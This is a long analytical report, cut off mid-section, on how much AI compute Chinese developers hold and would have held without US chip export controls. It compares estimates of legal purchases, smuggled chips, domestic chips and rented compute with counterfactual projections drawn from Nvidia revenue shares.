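# How much AI compute Chinese developers would have held without US export controls

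## The question, the units and the rules since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that Chinese companies have bought from abroad, and its American rival AMD supplies far fewer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule's stated purpose is to limit China's access to advanced computing for military modernization, including nuclear weapons, and for surveillance.

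People disagree about whether the controls have worked. The answer depends on how much computing power, or compute, Chinese developers would have today if the controls had never existed, which nobody can observe. People who credit the controls with holding China back assume that this amount is much more than China has now, while those who call the controls a failure assume that it is not.

The quantity at issue is the compute shortfall:

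*compute shortfall = counterfactual stock − realized stock*

The realized stock is the AI compute that Chinese developers actually have at a given date. The counterfactual stock is what they would have had then without the controls. Both have to be estimated. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to count the realized stock chip by chip and warns that nobody can know the answer within a tight range. The counterfactual stock is even harder to estimate, because no record can show how many H100s (Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023) a Chinese company would have ordered in a year when it could not order any, whereas better records could one day show how many chips smugglers carried into China.

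The number of chips the US blocked differs from the shortfall because Chinese companies responded to the controls by smuggling Nvidia chips, renting compute abroad and buying processors from Huawei, all of which count toward the realized stock. Without the controls, they would not have acquired some of this compute, since few companies would buy smuggled chips if they could order them from Nvidia. But Chinese companies would still have had limited budgets, Nvidia's suppliers would still have had limited capacity, and Beijing could still have pressed buyers toward Chinese chips. A projection that ignores those limits overstates the counterfactual stock, and therefore the effect of the controls.

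### The rules

The US has changed its rules several times, and not always in the same direction.

- October 2022: the US stops sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China, and the new rule allows them.
- October 2023: the US stops sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia designs the H20, which the tighter rule allows.
- April 2025: the US requires a license for the H20, and sales stop.
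- July 2025: the Trump administration says that it will allow H20 sales again.
- January 2026: the US begins to review licenses for the H200, a full-strength chip of the H100's generation, case by case.
- November 2026: the US extends its controls to data centers outside China that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

The 2022 rule did not cover the A800 and H800 because it applied only to chips that met both an arithmetic threshold and a communication threshold. For arithmetic, the Bureau of Industry and Security multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the threshold at 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second reaches it. For communication, the threshold was exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could therefore stay outside the rule by slowing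 the links between chips without reducing their arithmetic performance. According to ChinaTalk, the A800 and H800 had roughly the same arithmetic performance as the A100 and H100.

A year later the Bureau closed that route because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The new rule dropped the communication threshold, so a data-center chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a license even if its links to other chips were slow. It also set lower limits for chips with high performance for their area, because buyers could otherwise have combined many smaller chips to get the same performance. One of these limits was 2,400, just above the H20's score of about 2,370, which is calculated from its published speed.

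The US has since allowed some chip sales to China again, with conditions. By December 2025, the administration had approved the H20 only in limited quantities, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That same month, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, the legal news site JD Supra reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It caps shipments of a given chip to China at half the number its maker ships to US customers, and requires the exporter to certify that the sales will not delay US orders. The 2026 policy still limits the quality of chips as well as their quantity, and Beijing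 has placed its own limits on what Chinese companies may buy.

The latest change addresses a gap in the American rules, which governed where chips went and who bought them but let Chinese companies rent time on restricted chips in other countries. Representative Michael Lawler, whose bill to close this gap has passed the House, told Congress that physical export controls do not cover remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export advanced chips to a data center in any country if the exporter knows it will supply a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,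 with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million on the government's performance scale, summed over one data center or a group of linked ones. That is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that social media companies run, are exempt. The exemption could be large, because ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is among the Chinese companies with the biggest computing projects in Southeast Asia.

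### Measuring compute

These rules changed which chips China could buy as well as how many, so the number of chips is a poor measure of its compute. Compute is usually measured instead in H100-equivalents (H100e), where a chip's value is its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by an H100's. ChinaTalk uses this unit, following the research group Epoch AI. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that ChinaTalk believes Chinese companies bought equal only about 224,000 H100e. An A100 or A800 counts as a little under a third of an H100e, an H800 as one, and a B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, as about 2.5.

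Some authors convert by "total processing performance" instead, which gives different figures for newer chips. This measure, used in the US rules since 2023, multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the operation and takes the highest result across all bit lengths. The choice makes no difference for the H100 and its predecessors, because they process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers and so score the same at either length. Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. The B300, the flagship of that generation, does so three times as fast as with 8-bit numbers, which makes its score one and a half times as high. A B300 therefore counts as about 3.8 H100s by total processing performance, but roughly 2.5 by 8-bit speed.

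The difference matters because Blackwell chips are mostly in the counterfactual stock. China has some through smugglers and rents others abroad, but it would presumably have ordered a great many in 2025 and 2026 if it had been free to buy from Nvidia. Converting by total processing performance inflates the Blackwell part of the counterfactual stock by half and leaves the figures for the H20s and Huawei chips in the realized stock unchanged. IFP estimated in December 2025 that, with no exports and no smuggling, the US would have 21 times as much AI compute from 2026 production as China if Blackwells count at 8-bit speed, and 49 times as much if they count at their raw 4-bit speed. It preferred the 8-bit figure for most purposes because leading developers were not yet known to train large models in 4-bit arithmetic. The case for crediting 4-bit speed grows as developers learn to use 4-bit arithmetic.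 For comparing stocks built up since 2022, 8-bit speed remains the safer unit, because nearly every chip in them can use it.

Neither scale accounts for memory. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory for each word or fragment of a word it produces, and this often takes longer than the calculations. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read, therefore limits much of inference (running a trained model), while arithmetic more often limits training. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic performance but gave it high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for serving models to users, although it counts as only about a seventh of an H100. The H200 counts as exactly one H100e, although it has more and faster memory than the H100. A shortfall in H100e is thus mainly a shortfall in training capacity. It would be proportionally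 smaller if measured in memory bandwidth, because the H20s in the realized stock would count for far more.

The H100e conversion also uses every manufacturer's specifications without adjustment. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips fully meet their specifications, and IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters. If they are right, the H100e total somewhat overstates the usable compute in the realized stock.

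### Three alternative histories

"Without the export controls" can mean at least three different worlds, and estimates for one of them often turn up in arguments about another.

In the main case, the US restricts chipmaking equipment as it actually did, but does not restrict chip sales from October 2022 onward. Chinese companies can order H100s in 2023, H200s in 2024 and Blackwell chips in 2025 like any other customer, as far as their money and Nvidia's supply allow. China's own chipmakers face the obstacles they face now. This is the most useful case to estimate because most of the available evidence, including past sales, company budgets and H20 orders, concerns what Chinese companies would have bought.

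A broader counterfactual also removes the controls on chipmaking equipment. The two are easily confused because the October 2022 rule imposed both sets of controls. With free access to foreign tools, Chinese factories might also have produced more and better AI chips. The counterfactual stock would then depend on how quickly those factories would have advanced, which is a separate question and draws on different evidence.

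The narrowest alternative keeps the 2022 rule and removes only the later tightening. The A800 and H800 stay on sale, and Nvidia presumably goes on to make a Blackwell chip with slower links for the Chinese market. Measured in H100e, Chinese developers would hold almost as much compute as they would with no chip controls at all. The unit does not account for link speed, so an H800 counts as a full H100, and a B200 with slower links would still count as 2.5, even though slow links hamper training runs that spread one model over thousands of chips. On this measure, most of any shortfall must come from the October 2023 rule and its successors. The original 2022 rule may therefore have done little even if the controls as a whole did a great deal.

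Chips that Chinese companies bought before October 2022 cancel out in the comparison because they are in both the counterfactual and the realized stock. ChinaTalk estimates that the companies' A100 purchases before that date came to about 62,000 H100e.

### Compute held and compute used

Held compute means the chips that Chinese companies own. Used compute also includes what they rent, much of it abroad. The controls pushed companies from owning chips toward renting them. The US has long required a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary, but until November 2026 a Malaysian cloud company could often buy the same chips and rent them to that subsidiary.

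Suppose a Chinese company would have bought 100,000 H100e for its own data centers without the controls. Under the controls, it buys 40,000 and rents another 50,000 in Malaysia. It holds 60,000 fewer than it would have, but can use only 10,000 fewer. Either figure is a legitimate answer to a question about the controls, but it is a mistake to mix them, for example by comparing all the compute Chinese developers would have used with only the chips inside China. That would greatly overstate the shortfall, because compute that Chinese companies reach remotely makes up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total. Location is also an imperfect guide to ownership, since that remote share includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad for themselves.

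Rented compute is also easier to take away. Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies above the new threshold have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the rule's position on whether such arrangements were legal in the past. Until the deadline passes and the Bureau begins to grant or refuse licenses, estimates of used compute reflect a market in which renting abroad was mostly unrestricted.

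## How much AI compute Chinese developers have now

ChinaTalk published the most complete public count of Chinese compute in April 2026. The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with about 1.8 million inside China and 1 million abroad. Most of the data runs to roughly the end of 2025, but the figures for some small Chinese chipmakers stop in mid-2025.

| Channel | Chips | H100e | 90% range (H100e) |
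|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 1,966,000 | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| – Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | |
| – Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | |
| – Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | |
| – Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | |
| – AMD MI250X and MI308X | 36,000 | 22,000 | |
| Smuggled chips | | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 2,445,000 | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
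| – Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 | |
| – Nine other companies | 1,195,000 | 204,000 | |
| Compute used remotely | | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total is probably too wide. Its limits match the sums of the four channels' low and high estimates, and the true total would be near either limit only if ChinaTalk had erred in the same direction on every channel. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4 million, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

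### Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips

ChinaTalk is most confident about the legal purchases, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their revenue. It took these figures from Epoch AI, which estimates Nvidia's sales in China from revenue on the China-specific chips and Nvidia's statements about the Chinese market. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide.

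Huawei supplied more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. Based on Huawei's published specifications, a 910C counts as about 0.77 H100e and a 910B as about a third. The nine other companies have together sold nearly as many chips as Huawei, but their chips are slower. The largest of them, Alibaba's chip business T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, equivalent to about 70,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty about Chinese-made compute comes from converting the chips, especially Huawei's, into H100e.

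Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much lower figure for China's compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million of about 20 million H100e. That category covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and leaves out smuggled chips and rented compute. ChinaTalk's count includes about 1.16 million H100e of chips from the same three companies, but ChinaTalk took those numbers from Epoch AI, so the agreement isn't evidence for either figure. Using 5% as the compute available to China leaves out more than half of what ChinaTalk counts.

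### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk estimated smuggling separately for 2024 and 2025. For 2024, it used the median estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of 140,000 chips, and counted each as one H100. For 2025, it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates a result from randomly drawn values for each uncertain input and repeats this many thousands of times. The median result was 312,000 H100e. ChinaTalk had raised this by 30%, from 240,000, because US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

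Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI blended two separate estimates, one of chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain and one of chips resold in China. The two numbers should be about the same because a smuggled chip must be diverted and then find a buyer in China.

To estimate the number of diverted chips, Epoch AI started with the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. The Supermicro case (about 141,000) and the Megaspeed case (about 111,000) account for almost nine tenths of this. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that, according to Bloomberg, appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported. Epoch AI then lowered the total, because some allegations may be false and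 some of the chips may never have reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that range comes from the detection rate, the share of diverted compute that journalists and prosecutors have found. Epoch AI's central value is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. At 25%, a total of 530,000 H100e implies about 130,000 H100e in known cases that reached China. The same cases imply a total of about 165,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80%, and 1.3 million at 10%. There is little direct evidence for one rate over another, and Epoch AI based its central value partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

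The estimate from resold chips depends on different guesses. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China (38 to 150 for 2024) by the estimated number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that do not pass through these sellers. The median was 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The blended range is narrower than either of the two ranges it combines, which would be right only if the two estimates had independent errors. The estimates overlap to some extent, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggled chips the *Financial Times* found on sale in 2025 may include some from the Supermicro case.

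Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled, 23% more than ChinaTalk's estimate of 378,000. In H100e, Epoch AI's figure is almost 50% higher, because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. That assumption is better supported, since both the Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times* investigation point to substantial numbers of B200s.

Trade statistics are a partial check on the diversion estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. In Epoch AI's largest cases, the price was roughly $15,000 to $23,000 per H100e, so the unexplained $3.2 billion would buy about 140,000 to 210,000 H100e. Part of the gap may have other causes, and the known cases probably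 already include some of these chips. Still, such a large gap in trade with one country makes totals near the bottom of the diversion range hard to believe.

### Compute rented abroad

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100e from cloud providers. The range is wide because the lower end adds up what Chinese companies are known to rent, while the upper end is all the compute that cloud companies could rent to anybody. To calculate the upper end, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds left about 16 million, and subtracting the capacity that leading American AI developers use left 11 million. King then lowered the figure to 9 million after looking more closely at Nvidia's smaller customers.

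Chinese companies could be renting all of this only if nobody else rented any, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower end. Prices also suggest a figure near the lower end. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about $32,000 per H100e. At that price, 9 million H100e would cost about $290 billion, and the 1 million in ChinaTalk's count would cost about $33 billion.

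ChinaTalk's figure for remote compute, 1 million, comes from another simulation, which combines ranges for individual projects and adds an allowance for unreported compute. The range for ByteDance's cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, is the least certain. King's figure of 670,000 covers only known rentals, which may explain most of the difference.

Both figures could also be too high for the end of 2025 if they include clusters that were not yet running. Chips take months to go from sale to operation. The essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes a lag of one quarter and estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by then were probably operating.

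Chinese companies can apparently use offshore compute for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are feasible because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but this seems mistaken, since training requires fast links among the chips in a cluster, not between the cluster and the engineers who run it. A ChinaTalk reader suggested a more plausible obstacle: China restricts sending its users' data abroad. That would limit some training, but it doesn't justify leaving offshore compute out of the used total.

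### The estimate from demand

ChinaTalk also published an estimate based on the work Chinese AI systems do rather than on chip sales. It too came to 2.8 million H100e, and the two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished.

The demand-side analyst first estimated that Chinese AI services, including chatbots, business software, recommendation algorithms and surveillance, need 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users are often idle, for example at night, so he assumed that they are busy 55% of the time, which raises the estimate to 431,000 H100e.

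For training, he started from the computing time that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and scaled it up to about 298 million H100e-hours a year for all Chinese developers. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, that takes 128,000 H100e. Services and training together therefore need at least 558,000 H100e. Finally, he assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in operation at a given moment:

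*558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e*

This last step accounts for four fifths of the estimate. The 20% figure comes from conversations and from a commonly proposed range of 10% to 30%, which would put the total anywhere from 1.9 million to 5.6 million.

The step also appears to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at night and between training runs. If a fifth of all chips are running at a given moment, the step should divide only the running compute by 0.20. That is about 271,000 H100e (237,000 for services and an average of 34,000 for training), which would give a total of 1.4 million, half the published figure.

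The published figure is correct only if four fifths of China's chips are not in service at all, because they are in transit, in reserve or awaiting installation. That seems unlikely when smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. However, companies could be short of chips for training while slower chips sit unused.

The estimate of the work is also doubtful. A ChinaTalk reader pointed out that, according to the Chinese government, China processes 140 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write). ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, 140 trillion a day would take 7.3 million H100e running around the clock, about 30 times ChinaTalk's figure for all AI services. China is very unlikely to have that much compute. Chips probably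 handle much of this traffic far faster than ChinaTalk assumes, because small models need less compute per token than large ones, and reading a token usually takes less compute than writing one. ChinaTalk used the same rate to estimate business use, its largest category of services, so that estimate may be too high.

The match between the two totals therefore adds very little support for the chip count. The demand-side estimate is more useful as a minimum, because Chinese developers could hardly sustain their visible activity with much less than half a million H100e.

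### Official and customs figures

The Chinese government puts the country's AI compute at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion floating-point operations per second). The figure comes from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a ChinaTalk reader cited. The citation doesn't give the precision, which is needed to convert the figure to H100 equivalents (H100e). An H100 performs about 2 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and about 1 in 16-bit, so the official total equals about 800,000 H100e if it was measured in 8-bit, or 1.6 million if it was measured in 16-bit.

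The 16-bit reading is more likely. A100s and many Chinese chips can do 8-bit arithmetic only on whole numbers, so a floating-point total for all chips would probably use 16 bits. The 8-bit reading would also imply 800,000 H100e, far less than the 1.37 million that ChinaTalk counts in legally purchased and Chinese-made chips alone.

The official total of 1.6 million presumably leaves out data centers abroad, so it should be compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million inside China. The two are close but may not cover the same chips. The official total could include older and smaller processors that ChinaTalk did not count, and it could miss smuggled chips or chips not yet installed.

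Customs records lead to a similar figure. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Ten percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would be 2 million. The earlier 5% is lower because it leaves out smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese chipmakers. The 1.16 million H100e rises to about 2 million with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's 204,000 for the smaller makers. The customs data extend into 2026, so the match is only approximate.

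China's share of the number of chips is higher, about 18%, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same data. The average chip in China therefore has only about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. In ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, a later article that restates the total as 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e, the analysts warn that a single total leaves out important information. They count less than 600,000 H100e inside China from chips about as fast as an H100 or faster, which are the H800s and most of the smuggled chips. The rest of the compute inside China comes from slower chips, which are less suited to training large models.

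### Chips acquired in 2026

One forecast was that China would acquire another 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Measured by 8-bit speed, that is about 800,000 H100e, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. Legal H200 imports would supply about 60% of the total and Huawei's domestic production about 25%, with the rest coming from smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad.

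Most of the H200s have not arrived. In early November about 600,000 of them were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is more than the roughly 480,000 that the forecast implied for the whole year. Beijing has let some through, and several large internet companies have each obtained roughly 10,000, according to a Reuters report that Crawford (2026) cites in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*.

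The forecast of 200,000 H100e for Huawei looks sounder. In *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, the investment firm Wing VC expects a memory shortage to limit China's 2026 output to between 250,000 and 300,000 910C-class chips, or about 190,000 to 230,000 H100e. Without the H200s, the total forecast is only about 320,000 H100e for the year.

### Held and used totals

For smuggled chips, Epoch AI's estimate is preferable to ChinaTalk's because it takes better account of Blackwells. Combining it with ChinaTalk's figures for the other channels gives these totals for the end of 2025, with ranges that treat the errors in each channel as independent:

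| | Central estimate (H100e) | Rough 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Held compute (chips inside China) | 2.0 million | 1.5 to 3.0 million |
| Used compute (held plus remote) | 3.0 million | 2.4 to 4.3 million |

The total for held compute is slightly too low because it omits clusters that Chinese companies own abroad. It may also wrongly include some smuggled chips. If the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centers are still outside China and used by Chinese customers, their compute should be moved from the held total to the remote total.

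Chinese developers will probably hold about 2.4 million H100e of compute by the end of 2026, or 3 million if Beijing allows the chips in Hong Kong into mainland China. How much compute they will use is harder to project, because much of it depends on which overseas data centers get US licenses under the November rule.

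## Projecting from China's earlier share of Nvidia and AMD sales

The simplest way to estimate what Chinese companies would have bought is to assume that they would have kept the share of sales they had before the controls:

*counterfactual purchases = China's earlier share × later chip output*

The calculation is simple, so nearly all the disagreement is about which share to use. The candidate shares range from 26% down to about 5%, and they measure different things.

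### The candidate shares

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2022 was the last full one before the October 2022 rule. Nvidia (2022) reported $7.1 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong, for that year, or 26% of its $26.9 billion total. The share had been 25% in fiscal 2020 and 23% in fiscal 2021. The best argument for holding the share constant is that it changed little while Nvidia's total revenue grew about two and a half times.

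The 26% covers everything Nvidia sold, including graphics chips for games. For data center products alone, the usual range is 20% to 25%. The annual report doesn't show whether that range is right, because it breaks down revenue by country and by product but not by both together. Nvidia's later statements support the range. Lim (2024), in *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*, reported that Nvidia had previously put China at as much as a quarter of its data center revenue.

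The lowest candidate share dates from February 2024, when Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that China had fallen to a "mid-single-digit percentage" of data center revenue. She was discussing the first quarterly results after the October 2023 rule stopped sales of the A800 and H800. Five percent of that quarter's $18.4 billion would be about $0.9 billion. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* reports a significant decline and attributes it to US licensing requirements, but gives no percentage. Because the controls caused this low share, it isn't evidence of what China would have bought without them.

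### A worked example

IFP estimates that by the end of 2025 the world had installed 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s, 1.46 million H20s and 3.1 million Blackwell chips. Together they perform 21.43 zettaflops in 8-bit arithmetic (a zettaflop is a billion trillion operations per second). An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, so the total is about 10.8 million H100e.

The table applies three shares to that total. It counts all the Blackwells as 2025 output.

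| Chips made | World output (H100e) | China at 26% | China at 20% | China at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through 2023 | 0.90 million | 0.23 million | 0.18 million | 0.09 million |
| 2024 | 2.65 million | 0.69 million | 0.53 million | 0.27 million |
| 2025 | 7.28 million | 1.89 million | 1.46 million | 0.73 million |
| Total | 10.8 million | 2.8 million | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |

Two thirds of the compute dates from 2025, so the projection depends mostly on what China's share would have been that year, more than three years after the last data from before the controls. If the share had fallen gradually, from 25% through 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, Chinese companies would have bought about 1.8 million H100e.

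Perhaps 1 million H100e of Nvidia chips from these generations reached China anyway, made up of about 340,000 H100e of H800s and H20s and perhaps 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips. Chinese companies would have bought nearly three times that amount at a 26% share, but hardly more than that amount at 10%. The 2.8 million in the table matches ChinaTalk's total for Chinese compute only by coincidence, since that total includes Chinese-made chips and compute rented abroad.

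The estimate also depends on which total the 26% is applied to. Epoch AI counts 20 million H100e of AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and 26% of that would be 5.2 million. IFP's narrower total is the better base for estimating purchases, because Epoch AI's count includes chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves and generally rent out instead of selling. Chinese companies could not have bought a quarter of those chips with or without controls. Using IFP's total still assumes that world output would have stayed at its actual level, so China's extra chips would have had to come from other buyers.

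### AMD

AMD would add little to these figures. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of China's AI compute market before the controls at about 90%, which leaves about 10% for AMD, Huawei and everyone else. If AMD had supplied all of that, the 2.8 million H100e would rise by roughly 300,000.

AMD's known sales to China are far smaller than Nvidia's. ChinaTalk counts 22,000 H100e, about 5% of the compute that China bought legally from foreign companies. The controls also held down AMD's sales, so its share could have been higher without them. IFP leaves AMD out of its projections because AMD's market share is small compared with those of Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

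### What the 26% measures

In fiscal 2022, gaming brought in 46% of Nvidia's revenue and data centers 39%. By fiscal 2026, data centers brought in 90%. The projection therefore takes China's 26% share from a time when gaming was Nvidia's largest business and applies it to a company that sells almost entirely to data centers.

The 26% figure could overstate or understate China's share of Nvidia's data center revenue. Nvidia's revenue from China in fiscal 2022 was smaller than its worldwide revenue from products other than data center chips, so in principle Chinese customers could have bought no data center products. If they had bought only data center products, they would have accounted for 67% of data center revenue. Neither extreme is realistic, but the 26% figure alone rules out little in between. The range of 20% to 25% for China's share of data center revenue is a better input, though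 it is less well documented.

Another problem is that in fiscal 2022 Nvidia assigned revenue to the place where it first sent the bill, even if the final customer was somewhere else. By that measure Taiwan was its largest market, at $8.5 billion, and the United States accounted for only 16% of sales. Taiwanese companies assemble servers and graphics cards for customers around the world, so a Chinese internet company's servers could count as Taiwanese revenue. Conversely, a graphics card assembled in China and sold in Germany could count as Chinese revenue. Nvidia's filing does not show which error is larger.

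The method also treats China's share of revenue as its share of compute. That was reasonable when Chinese and American companies bought the same A100s at similar prices, but not once Chinese companies were buying China-specific chips. IFP estimates that an H20 cost about $11,500, and it supplies 0.15 H100e, so its buyer paid about $77,000 per H100e. A B300, at a reported $53,000, costs about $21,000 per H100e. After 2023, China's share of Nvidia's revenue therefore overstates its share of the compute by a wide margin.

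### Whether the share would have held

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first controls, so Nvidia never sold freely to China while companies everywhere were racing to buy AI chips. China's share might have fallen during that race even without the controls.

American buyers led the growth in Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's data center revenue rose 217% in fiscal 2024, and large cloud providers made up more than half of it in the last quarter of that year. Revenue from customers headquartered in the United States grew from $31.5 billion in fiscal 2024 to $149.6 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Nvidia's latest annual report. Total data center revenue grew 18-fold between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2026, from $10.6 billion to $193.7 billion. To keep a quarter of that revenue, Chinese companies would have had to raise their annual purchases from about $2.7 billion to $48 billion.

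Another method extends China's own growth from before the controls. Nvidia's revenue from China grew from $2.7 billion in fiscal 2020 to $7.1 billion in fiscal 2022, or 61% a year. If China accounted for a quarter of data center revenue in fiscal 2022 and its data center purchases had kept growing at that rate, they would have totaled $40 billion from fiscal 2023 through 2026, including $18 billion in the last year. Nvidia's data center revenue over those years was $371 billion, so China's share would have been 11%, or about 1.2 million H100e. With a constant 25% share, China would have spent $93 billion.

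The 61% growth rate includes gaming chips, which probably makes it too low for data centers. Nvidia's worldwide data center revenue grew 89% a year over the same two years, partly because the company acquired the networking firm Mellanox. If Chinese data center purchases had continued at that pace, China's share over the four years would have been 18%, or 1.9 million H100e.

Even this estimate may be too low. The same 89% trend, applied to the whole world, predicts $263 billion of data center revenue over those four years, and Nvidia took in 41% more. Chinese companies were also building language models and would surely have done some of that extra buying. Extending the old trend leaves out any effect of the boom on their spending, while holding their share constant assumes that the boom would have raised it by the same percentage as everyone else's.

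Sales in 2023 come closest to a direct test, because Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 that year. IFP estimates that the world had installed 900,000 H100s and H800s by the end of 2023. ChinaTalk counts 116,000 H800s sold to China, or 13% of that total. China's share would probably have been somewhat higher without controls, since H800 sales stopped that autumn and the count leaves out smuggled H100s, although buying ahead of an expected ban could have raised the 13% figure. Applying 13% to IFP's full total gives 1.4 million H100e.

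Domestic competition could also have reduced Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that this share had dropped to 50%, Blablová and Rahman note. Most of that drop presumably came from the controls, which left Chinese buyers choosing between weakened Nvidia chips and domestic ones. But Huawei was selling accelerators before 2022. Losing sales to Huawei would lower the projection for Nvidia but would lower China's total compute by less.

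A share of 13% to 20% fits this evidence better than 26%. That range implies purchases of 1.4 million to 2.2 million H100e through 2025.

### Nvidia's figures by customer headquarters

Nvidia's latest annual report seems to contradict the idea that China's share collapsed after the October 2023 rule. It now sorts revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters:

| Fiscal year | Ending | Revenue from customers based in China, including Hong Kong | Share of total revenue |
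|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

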